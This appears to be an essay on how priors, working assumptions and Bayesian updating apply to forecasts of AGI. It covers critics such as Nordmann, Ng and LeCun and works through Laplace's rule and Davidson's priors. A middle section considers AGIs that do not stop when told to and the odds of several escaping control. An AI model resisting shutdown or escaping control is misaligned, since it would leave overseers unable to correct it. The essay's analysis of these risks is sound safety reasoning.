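# Priors and Assumptions in Reasoning About AGI Before It Is Built

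## AGI, priors and assumptions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. By most definitions, nobody has built one. Governments, companies and researchers still plan for it, so they have to make assumptions about when it will come, how capable it will be, how many such systems there will be, and whether people will be able to direct or stop them. Nobody can check these assumptions against a real system, and some critics dismiss the whole discussion for that reason. Judging whether they are right requires first a clearer idea of what people mean by AGI, and then some vocabulary from probability theory and the philosophy of belief.

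### Where the bar stands

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001. Writers have since defined it by very different thresholds.

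In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. They concede that this doesn't specify which work qualifies or how much of it is "most". At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This standard requires higher performance over a narrower field, since it excludes physical work such as wiring a house. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) set the highest bar of the three. They asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better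 and more cheaply than human workers, a condition they call high-level machine intelligence.

Papers can use the same label for different thresholds. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, also surveyed experts about "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues warn readers about this sort of confusion, but at one point they attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to the dates that Grace and colleagues collected. The same percentile can also refer to different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues would measure a 99th-percentile system against a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, whereas Shah and colleagues have skilled adults in mind.

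Survey answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In a survey by Grace and colleagues in autumn 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. It is hard to see what occupation could be left once machines do every task better and more cheaply, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

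Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the general problem an "illusion of consensus", in which people share a word and suppose they share a goal. They want researchers to give up AGI as a goal, but for reasoning about the future it is enough to state what would count as AGI when making a claim about it. In September 2026 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of the model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test.

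### What existing systems can do

By December 2026 the best models can carry out very large technical projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than a thousand subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In September 2026 OpenAI put forward a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as reported by the AGI Society, an unreleased model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had estimated that feats of that kind were 27 years away, but OpenAI put its proof forward about three years after the survey.

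The failures cluster on tasks where no machine can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's ordinary work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in one round. Hong later tested six newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working unaided, had a success rate of 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% on those that would take four to eight. The testing organisation METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's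 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AGI has plainly not been built yet if the term means machines that do every task. Judging by Epoch's results, it probably hasn't been built if the term means machines that do most economically valuable work. The answer is less clear for a lower bar. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and answers "almost". One of his examples is a research paper the model wrote, which had a clever design and an important question but ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

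### Four things people call assumptions

When somebody complains that a claim about AGI "just assumes" something, the complaint could be aimed at any of four quite different things.

A person holds a belief with some degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence and measure from 0 to 1. For instance, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has a credence of 0.5 that by 2030 some AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. A credence should follow the evidence, so it isn't sensible to raise it because a higher figure would be convenient.

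A prior is the credence someone has in a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. It can draw on earlier evidence, so a forecaster who has studied computing trends for ten years still has a prior about what next month's test results will show. After the forecaster updates on those results, the new credence becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

A working assumption is a claim that someone takes as given for the purpose of planning or argument. In 1992, the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen explained how this attitude, which they call acceptance, differs from belief. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. Bratman adds that what a person accepts can vary with the context and can properly depend on practical reasons. In one of his examples,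 a man deciding whether to start a building project has a range of estimates for its total cost. Because running out of money halfway would be so bad, he plans as though the cost will be at the top of the range. If he were offered a bet on the actual cost, he would reason from the whole range again. This is consistent, because his belief about the cost is the same in both cases.

Shah and colleagues treat the arrival date of powerful AI in much the same way. They say they are highly uncertain about it but find arrival by 2030 plausible, so they concentrate on safety measures that engineers could quickly add to current training methods. They don't claim to know that AGI will come by 2030, so objecting that nobody knows this doesn't contradict their position. A better objection would be that arrival by 2030 is implausible, or that preparing for it takes effort that slower, more thorough methods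 need.

Last, a scenario is a course of events against which planners test their plans, without having to believe it or base their plans on it. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts this way, following the example of defence planning, where officials prepare for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding without first agreeing on how probable each one is. Planners can consider several incompatible scenarios at once, whereas the premises of a single plan must be compatible. The danger is mistaking a scenario for a forecast. If a story about AGI has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about a 17% chance of happening, however natural each step seems.

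### How evidence changes a prior

Bayes' rule connects a prior to the credence that should replace it. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In 2021, the researcher Tom Davidson gave a probability of 8% to AGI arriving by 2036. As odds, that prior is 8 to 92. If we then found evidence that was five times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, we would multiply the odds by five to get 40 to 92, which is a probability of 40/132, or about 30%.

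The same evidence can move two people with different priors from 1% to about 5% and from 50% to 83%. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would take them to about 20% and 96%. Enough evidence will therefore outweigh most disagreements about the prior, but the pieces of evidence must be independent. Two test scores that both rose because a company trained its model on similar exercises are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

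The likelihood ratio also explains why an impressive result can be weak evidence. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and 62.7% with the test's standard software. The test's makers had cautioned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Suppose we start again from 8%, this time as the probability that a given model is an AGI, and that an AGI would have a 95% chance of a near-perfect score while a lesser model would have a 60% chance. (The 95% and 60% are invented.) The ratio is then about 1.6, and a near-perfect score raises the probability only to 12%. The more often lesser models would pass, the weaker the evidence, and there are reasons to expect that they often would. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that benchmark designers tend to favour tasks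 that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model to the test.

Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. It does not supply the likelihood ratio either, and for AGI both are matters of judgment.

### When an assumption is warranted

Nobody can reason about AGI without assumptions, so the useful distinction is between warranted and unwarranted ones. From here on, "warranted" means that the person making the assumption can state what supports it, knows how it could fail, and knows what would happen to the conclusion if it did.

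Sarma and colleagues, for example, make their assumptions explicit, so readers can see where to disagree. Their analysis largely assumes that investment in AI, the scaling-up of models and the resulting improvement will all continue. In support, they cite regularities in how ability grows with computing power, the amount of capital that investors have committed, and a marked shift in expert opinion towards earlier dates for AGI. These three kinds of evidence may overlap a good deal, because investors and experts have presumably been watching the same scaling trends. Sarma and colleagues also list ways the assumption could fail, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. If it did fail, they say, questions about the timing of AGI would matter less and ordinary innovation policy would take their place.

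Huang's announcement is weak by comparison. It doesn't define AGI, so no result could count for or against it, and it has no specific implications.

An assumption can be warranted without being probable. The man with the building project has good grounds for planning on the highest estimate even if he thinks the true cost will be lower. A lucky guess is not warranted, even though it turns out to be true, because it has no stated support. An assumption needs no defense if the conclusion is the same whether the assumption is true or false, and this is the case in many arguments.

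### Capability, number and controllability

Much of what people conclude about AGI depends on what they assume about how capable it will be, how many such systems there will be, and whether people will be able to reliably direct, correct or stop them. For example, a company might want an AGI to run its research computers and propose a single safeguard, a team of engineers who read the system's work and can shut it down.

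Under the first set of assumptions, the AGI is about as capable as the engineers, is the only one in the world, and stops when told to. The safeguard then looks adequate, because the engineers can follow what the system does and shut it down when they catch a serious mistake.

If the system is instead far more capable than the engineers, they can still shut it down, but they may no longer be able to tell when they should. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability widens. They plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems, and the company would need to do something similar.

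If the capability is returned to its earlier level but there are fifty AGIs, owned by rival firms in several countries, the engineers' switch works as well as before but stops only one of the fifty. Some harms would come from interactions among the systems and their owners, and no single company could prevent those by supervising its own machine well. The safeguard would have to include agreements between firms, and probably between governments.

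If the single system still has human ability but does not reliably stop when told to, the engineers may find a problem by reading its work and be unable to end it. In that case, the company should not give it the job.

The answers also affect one another. If each AGI has a 5% chance of escaping control and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of ten escapes is about 40%. If the ten are copies of one model with a shared flaw, they will tend to fail together. The chance of any escape then falls back towards 5%, but an escape would involve all ten at once.

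## The objection that claims about an unbuilt technology rest on assumptions

The company in the last example needed a different safeguard under each set of assumptions, and it had no AGI to show which set was right. A critic could fairly ask what the exercise was for. Written out as an argument, the complaint goes like this:

1. Claims about AGI rest on assumptions.
2. Nobody can test these assumptions before an AGI exists.
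3. Assumptions that nobody can test do not warrant any conclusions.
4. Therefore claims about AGI warrant no conclusions, and discussing them is idle.

Claims about AGI rest on assumptions, as does every claim about the future. An engineer who says that a planned bridge will carry forty-tonne lorries makes assumptions about the steel, the traffic and the bridge's maintenance. Grunwald and Frigo (2026) point out in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* that there are no data from the future, so people who assess a new technology have to project from the present using models and theories, often from economics or engineering. Pension forecasts also rely on assumptions, and that doesn't make them pointless. A critic who dismisses discussion of AGI therefore has to show that its assumptions are worse than these, and the critic's answer is that nobody can test them.

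That is only partly right. The assumption that people will be able to control AGI is too big to test all at once, but smaller parts of it can be tested separately. The company was relying on its engineers to notice serious mistakes when they read the system's work. It could plant mistakes in an existing model's work and count how many the engineers catch. This would not show whether they would do as well with a far more capable system, so the step from existing systems to AGI would remain untested, but not the whole assumption.

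How much such claims rest on assumptions depends partly on how far the technology has come. Brey (2012) observes that while researchers are still working on basic methods, the devices that will result may be unknown, and reflection on the consequences may be "wholly speculative". This was a fair description of AGI in 1997, when Gubrud used the term. It fits less well now that companies sell general-purpose models and are trying to turn them into AGI.

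The claim that untestable assumptions warrant no conclusions is true of unconditional conclusions but not of conditional ones. For example, we can conclude that if ten AGIs were copies with a shared flaw, they would tend to fail together, without assuming that ten AGIs will ever exist. A firm choosing between ten copies and ten different models can use this, though it can't conclude that ten AGIs will in fact fail together.

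Even a government that draws no conclusions about AGI before it is built must either fund safety research or not fund it. If untestable assumptions justified no conclusions, we could not use them to conclude that the subject is safe to ignore.

The objection is therefore not decisive. But the defence against it works only if people keep treating their conclusions as conditional on their assumptions, which they often fail to do.

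### How the "if" disappears

The fullest philosophical version of the objection comes from a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In the early 2000s, its promoters were promising brain implants, vastly longer lives and machines that would build goods atom by atom, and ethicists had begun to debate how society should respond. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) argued that much of this debate was a mistake. He described a type of statement that starts with a technical possibility but, by the end, treats it as a fact whose consequences we must deal with now.

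In an example about research on ageing, Nordmann accepts as legitimate the claim that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would face the question of whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. But people can shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research will soon bring immortality is complicit in murder. Unlike the original question, this accuses people who don't yet have a cure, so it could be fair only if the research was likely to succeed in time. Nobody Nordmann quotes goes quite that far. The campaigner Aubrey de Grey comes closest, since he sees no difference between saving a life with medicine and saving it by defeating ageing.

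Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, analyses statements of this type, such as the claim that molecular manufacturing will arrive within 20 to 50 years, that it will bring global abundance, and that we therefore need to reorganise the economy. Someone who debates only the last step, even to argue that the economy should stay as it is, has already accepted the first two. Urueña adds that well-supported forecasts can be abused in the same way, because people can treat a likely future as the only one. The opposite mistake, treating the future as too abstract, is sometimes worse, and he gives climate change as an example.

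Extrapolation makes it particularly easy to forget that a forecast depends on an assumption. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress". The writers don't explain what would stay similar, and neither of two possible readings leads to 2020. If the speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, patients would have caught up with speech by about 2013 (taking speech as 150 words a minute and a letter as eight bits). If it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, they would have reached only about 22 letters a minute in 2020.

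Nordmann's more basic complaint about the workshop's forecast is that thoughts have meaning, and he sees no existing trend that leads from steering a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. Extending a line of AI test scores until it reaches "human level" can have the same problem, because the scores may be accurate and still measure the wrong thing.

### Scarce attention and unintelligible questions

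Nordmann also calls ethical concern a scarce resource. This is a separate objection, because it would apply even to someone who reasoned flawlessly about the distant future. While ethicists were discussing machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' moods as soon as they were switched on. The treatment, which Nordmann thought deserved the attention more, relieved tremors and severe depression and raised awkward questions about who should control the electrodes.

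His remaining objection is that some of the questions are unintelligible. He argues that we can't imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge whether an "enhanced" humanity would be better. Nobody can say, for example, whether the species would improve if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. Enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a machine with adjustable settings and asking for higher ones, such as a longer life or a quicker mind.

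This argument has little bearing on most claims about AGI, whatever its merits against human enhancement. People can understand questions such as whether a system can do an accountant's job, how many such systems there are, and whether they stop when told to, and could check the answers once the systems existed. The argument is stronger against claims about what a civilisation remade by AGI ought to value.

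### The Netherlands under water

Nordmann doesn't reject every conditional about the future. In a footnote he considers the statement that the Netherlands will be submerged within a few decades if current warming trends continue. The forecast is much too drastic, but Nordmann notes that people responded by asking whether there was reason to think the trends would continue and whether anything could stop them, rather than by drawing up an ethics for life under water. These questions are about the present and the past, so there is evidence to examine.

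We can put a claim about AGI in the same form: if investment and computing power keep growing as they have, somebody will build AGI by a certain date. Someone who takes this seriously should start by looking at chip production, budgets and test results, as Sarma and colleagues did. That is roughly what Nordmann asks for. But nobody has a model that connects computing power to general ability the way physicists' models connect warming to sea level. Even if we knew that the growth would continue, we would be much less sure of what follows from it than we are with warming.

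He also suggests that an extrapolation is reasonable if it underlies research that somebody is paying for now. AGI easily meets this test today, since several companies are openly spending money to build it. But funding only shows that somebody believes in a project, as when princes paid for alchemy.

Much of this objection rests on a distinction between physical and technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. Nordmann thinks the promises made for nanotechnology depend on confusing the two. The blog post *Against nanoethics* quotes his protest that a citizen is "overtaxed" if he must prepare for people soon engineering everything that a few natural laws permit. It also reports that he asked for an academy of sciences to find out whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, so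 he didn't oppose all inquiry into the future, but wanted feasibility studied before ethics.

The distinction matters for AGI because proving that no law of nature forbids a machine with human abilities does not show that anybody will work out how to make one, let alone by 2030. What is technically possible also changes with time. Nordmann borrows an example from the logician Alasdair Urquhart of something that exists in pure mathematics but that people may be unable to construct. The example is a program that succeeds at Turing's imitation game by passing for a human in typed conversation, which chatbots now do.

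### Replies from other philosophers

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache answered that the concern about speculation is a distraction. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, which can include an unlikely event if it would be bad enough. In her view, a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

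Invented figures show how Roache's reply works. Suppose a month's work on any hazard would prevent 1% of the deaths expected from it. If one hazard is certain to kill 1,000 people, the month saves ten lives. If another has a 1% chance of killing ten million, the month saves a thousand lives on average, so it is better spent on the unlikely hazard. But if the chance is one in a million, the month saves only a tenth of a life on average. Roache is right that a scenario shouldn't be ignored just because it is speculative. But her method requires a probability, so it still needs the scrutiny of credibility that Nordmann asked for.

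Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, restated the case for scientists, without the charge of unintelligibility. The editors of a book on nanoethics had suggested that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores what else people could have done with the time. They also look more closely at brain implants that read thoughts. Sensors were improving quickly, but the implants would need similar progress in linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology, where progress tends to be much slower. A technology that depends on several fields can't arrive until the slowest of them has made the necessary progress.

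They recommend that people discuss the "quality of promises", since hardly anyone has an incentive to check a promise or hold its author to it. Ethicists can make this problem worse, because debating a promised technology makes the promise more credible. The technology's most visionary promoters are therefore the first to call for an ethical debate. This is a good reason to check what promoters say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

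Armin Grunwald, who heads the German parliament's technology assessment office, offered a compromise in a 2010 paper. In a later chapter based on that paper, he accepts speculation about future technologies, provided that people clarify what sort of knowledge it rests on. He calls the result explorative philosophy and denies that it is ever applied ethics. On this view, someone may usefully work out what a world with fifty AGIs would be like, but should not present the result as advice to a regulator without evidence that such a world is likely enough to plan for.

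According to Umbrello (2019), in *Explorative Nanophilosophy as Tecnoscienza*, the argument over nanotechnology faded without a winner, and academic journals almost entirely stopped publishing purely speculative work on the subject. Umbrello describes atom-by-atom manufacturing as still crude and limited to a handful of materials, so the doubters were closer to right in that case. He groups it with fusion power and artificial superintelligence as high-stakes technologies with uncertain prospects that struggle to attract investment, though AI, at least, no longer does.

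### Overpopulation on Mars and the safety of turbojets

The best-known version of this objection for AI comes from Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he made it in February 2015. He told an interviewer, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overcrowded in a few hundred years, he said, but working on the problem now would not be productive. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, and again in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

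Ng made one claim about dates and another about usefulness. On dates, he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. By 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues were thinking in decades. Ng pointed to translation software as evidence for his doubts. It had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it still translated far worse than people did, so he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. New ideas turned out to matter a great deal, but one of the most important, the transformer design behind today's language models, came out in 2017. It is hard to predict how long a new idea will take just from knowing that one is needed.

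His claim about usefulness was more defensible. If nobody can do anything helpful about a problem yet, it makes little difference how serious it will be. In 2015 there were no general-purpose systems to test safeguards on. Now there are, and engineers can run experiments like the one with planted mistakes.

Ng also worried that talk of evil AI was distracting people from job losses, which is the same as Nordmann's point about scarce concern. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, says that people have asked him to keep quiet about catastrophic risks for similar reasons. He replies that nobody tells campaigners to stop discussing climate change because it distracts from child labour, and that people worried about present or future harms both want public oversight of AI. This is a reasonable answer to a demand for silence, but it doesn't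 settle how to divide a research budget, where funding work on one problem leaves less money for another.

In mid-2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets had been invented, TechSpot reported. That October he told the Financial Times that regulating AI at that point would be like regulating jet airlines before they existed, according to Gizmodo. The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a version of the comparison set in 1920.

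1930 is a poor choice of year for LeCun's point, because Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet that January. The engine was physically possible, but nobody could build one yet, and Whittle did not have one running until 1937. An engineer who knew about steam turbines could still have asked in 1930 what would happen if a blade broke off at full speed, even though nobody could have said how often mechanics should inspect the engine. LeCun is right that detailed safety rules have to wait for a design, but people can ask some safety questions before then.

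LeCun also told Time that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become so safe. The magazine's editors added a note about the harm caused by that trial and error. People died in early crashes, and designers learned from the crashes. Trial and error works as long as survivors can correct the mistake, so anyone who recommends it for AGI is assuming that people would survive a mistake and be able to correct it.

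When LeCun spoke to the BBC, OpenAI's GPT-4 was about three months old. Now that the public can use models as capable as Fable 5.2, it is harder to argue that there is nothing yet to examine. LeCun could answer that these models are the wrong thing to examine, since Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. If he is right, testing them may tell us as little about superintelligence as testing propeller planes would about jets. But this answer is itself an assumption about how an unbuilt technology will work.

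### Sceptics make assumptions too

The claims that AGI is centuries away, that it will be harmless and that people will easily control it also rest on assumptions. Critics who dismiss worries about AGI as speculative often depend on one of these claims. LeCun told the BBC flatly that AI would not take over the world, and Digital Watch reports his confidence that AI systems can be safe by design. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more explicit about their assumption. They reject scenarios in which AI advances suddenly, so they see no need to imagine a world further in the future than the one they describe.

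Bengio complains that many of the arguments he hears for not worrying are just the intuitions of people who feel certain. He also recalls that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, expected such abilities to be decades away. Experts were confident in that reassuring forecast and it was wrong, so arguments for not worrying need evidence as much as arguments for worrying do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2006, in a passage that Nordmann quotes. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty, and compares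 this to creationists' demand for equal standing for their doctrine because biologists have no absolute proof of theirs.

Nordmann's objection is a little unfair, since Bostrom asks readers only to consider the possibility, which they could do while giving it a 5% chance. But Nordmann is right that Bostrom's passage contains no evidence about AI. Google DeepMind now plans for the possibility that Nordmann called incredible, but that doesn't improve Bostrom's argument. Bostrom could have written the same lines about molecular manufacturing, since nobody had proved it impossible and a picture of 2050 without it also rested on an assumption.

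So the symmetry reply shows only that sceptics need evidence. A lack of support for "AGI will be harmless" does not imply that AGI will be dangerous, or even that danger is as likely as safety. Bengio gets from uncertainty to precaution by adding a claim about the stakes, that the possible harm is extreme. This raises the question of who should bear the burden of proof.

A sceptic can also avoid the reply by making no prediction. Someone who says "I have no idea when AGI will come or what it will be like" has not assumed that it is far off. But if she goes on to say that researchers should spend their time on something else, she needs to believe that AGI is unlikely to come soon, that it would do little harm, or that early work on it is useless. Ng gave reasons of this kind, so they can be checked.

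### Rules for stating a conditional

Nordmann and the other critics were right about a good deal of careless reasoning, and their complaints translate into instructions for anyone making a claim about AGI:

- Keep the "if" attached to everything that depends on it, including the recommendation at the end.
- Say what present evidence bears on the "if", and what would count against it.
- Say whether "possible" means that natural law allows something or that people could build it. If it means that people could build it, name the advances that are still missing.
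- Support each step between the technology and the recommendation separately.
- When recommending action now, say what people can usefully do now and what they would have to give up to do it.
- Hold reassuring claims to the same standard.

In 2007 Nordmann criticised a claim that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we need to change the criminal law to hold machines responsible. At the time, the "if" looked like the weak part of the claim. It is stronger now that OpenAI's agents do some of the company's research unaided. But anyone making the claim would still have to show that existing law leaves nobody responsible when such a system does harm, which lawyers could investigate today. If the law does have that gap, legislators could close it by making the developer or the owner liable, so the case for prosecuting machines would need a separate argument, however capable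 they become.

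## Starting probabilities from ignorance and from past technologies

Bayes' rule doesn't supply a prior, so people have based priors on ignorance, by giving equal probability to possibilities when they see no reason to favour one over another, and on history, by asking how often comparable projects succeeded. Tom Davidson used both approaches to estimate an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. He did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and published enough detail for readers to redo most of the calculations.

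### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. It works well for dice because a die's six faces are alike in every respect that affects how it lands, and nobody would seriously propose a different list of outcomes.

The arrival of AGI has no obvious list of possibilities to treat as equally likely. If we divide the future into AGI arriving by 2036 and not arriving by then, each possibility gets 50%. If we divide it into arrival by 2036, arrival between 2037 and 2100, and arrival later or never, then arrival by 2036 gets 33%. We could reach almost any answer by dividing the future differently, without learning anything about AI.

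In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an example of the difficulty. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about it. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less? That covers half the range of possible lengths, so indifference gives 1/2. But we could equally describe the cube by the area of one face, which is between 0 and 4 cm². A cube with a 1 cm side has a face of 1 cm², so the answer becomes 1/4. By volume, the range is 0 to 8 cm³ and the answer is 1/8. The question and the cube are the same each time, so at most one of these answers can be right.

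Knowing how the factory determines the size of its cubes would tell us which probability is right. It is 1/2 if a worker sets the side length by spinning a dial, and 1/8 if a machine pours a random amount of molten iron into an adjustable mould. But somebody who knows this is no longer reasoning from ignorance. Arguments that spread probability evenly over the goals an AI might have face the same problem, because there are many ways to count goals.

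### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to events that either happen or fail to happen on repeated occasions, such as the sun rising each morning. Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of success, that we don't know p, and that we treat all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For any given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the values of p gives:

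chance of n failures in a row = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

We can get the same result without calculus. We draw p at random between 0 and 1, then draw another random number for each trial, and count the trial as a success if its number is below p. All n trials fail exactly when p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that all n trials fail is 1/(n + 1).

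By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of another failure when n have already happened, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That leaves a chance of 1/(n + 2) for success on the next trial, and this is Laplace's rule for a run of failures. For a longer stretch, the division gives:

chance of m more failures after n failures = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

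*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) first applies the rule to AGI, which it defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. It treats each calendar year as a trial and starts counting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. Under the rule, the chance of 16 more failures in a row is 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

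The same rule that gives this moderate-sounding estimate would have been far too optimistic in 1956. It gives success a chance of 1/2 before any trials have taken place, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first year of research becomes 12/13, or about 92%. As in the cube factory example, treating all monthly chances as equally likely is a different assumption from treating all yearly chances as equally likely, and ignorance gives us no reason to prefer either.

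By 2020, the length of a trial hardly mattered. With monthly trials, there had been 768 failures and 192 trials remained before the end of 2036, so the chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by then was 769/961, also about 80%. The optimistic starting probability still mattered. Someone who starts at 50% has no reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year except that it hasn't arrived so far. But anyone in 1956 could have given another reason, that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Davidson compares the mistake of ignoring such evidence to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, as though we knew nothing about buildings.

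Statisticians have other priors for expressing ignorance, but they don't help much here. The Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to values of p near 0 and 1, also starts at 50%. It gives about an 11% chance of AGI by 2036, so two reasonable priors for expressing ignorance produce results that differ by almost a factor of two.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the assumption that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, but asks the forecaster to choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves unspecified.

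The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial, or unit of effort, would have produced AGI. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, but Davidson prefers 1/300 when a trial is one year.

A second input, the number of virtual successes, controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The name comes from imagining that some trials took place before the real ones. Laplace's rule is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to having seen one success and 299 failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n real failures:

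chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n/v)

Suppose someone starts with a 1/100 chance of success per year and then sees 50 years of failure. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson thinks 1/600 is an overreaction, because 50 failures would not greatly surprise someone who gave each year a 1% chance. He uses between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

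The forecaster must also choose when to start counting, which Davidson calls the regime start-time. Failures before that date should be only weak evidence about the chances after it. Besides 1956, he considers 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have, and 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, so those years should count for much less than recent ones. When Davidson weights the years by technological progress, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 trials, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about a 3% chance.

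Finally, the trial definition sets the unit of effort, which can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total time researchers have spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop an AI system. Davidson uses percentages for research time and computing power because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude that AGI requires.

Now take the simplest case, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and calendar years as trials. After 64 failures the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364, and the chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 is:

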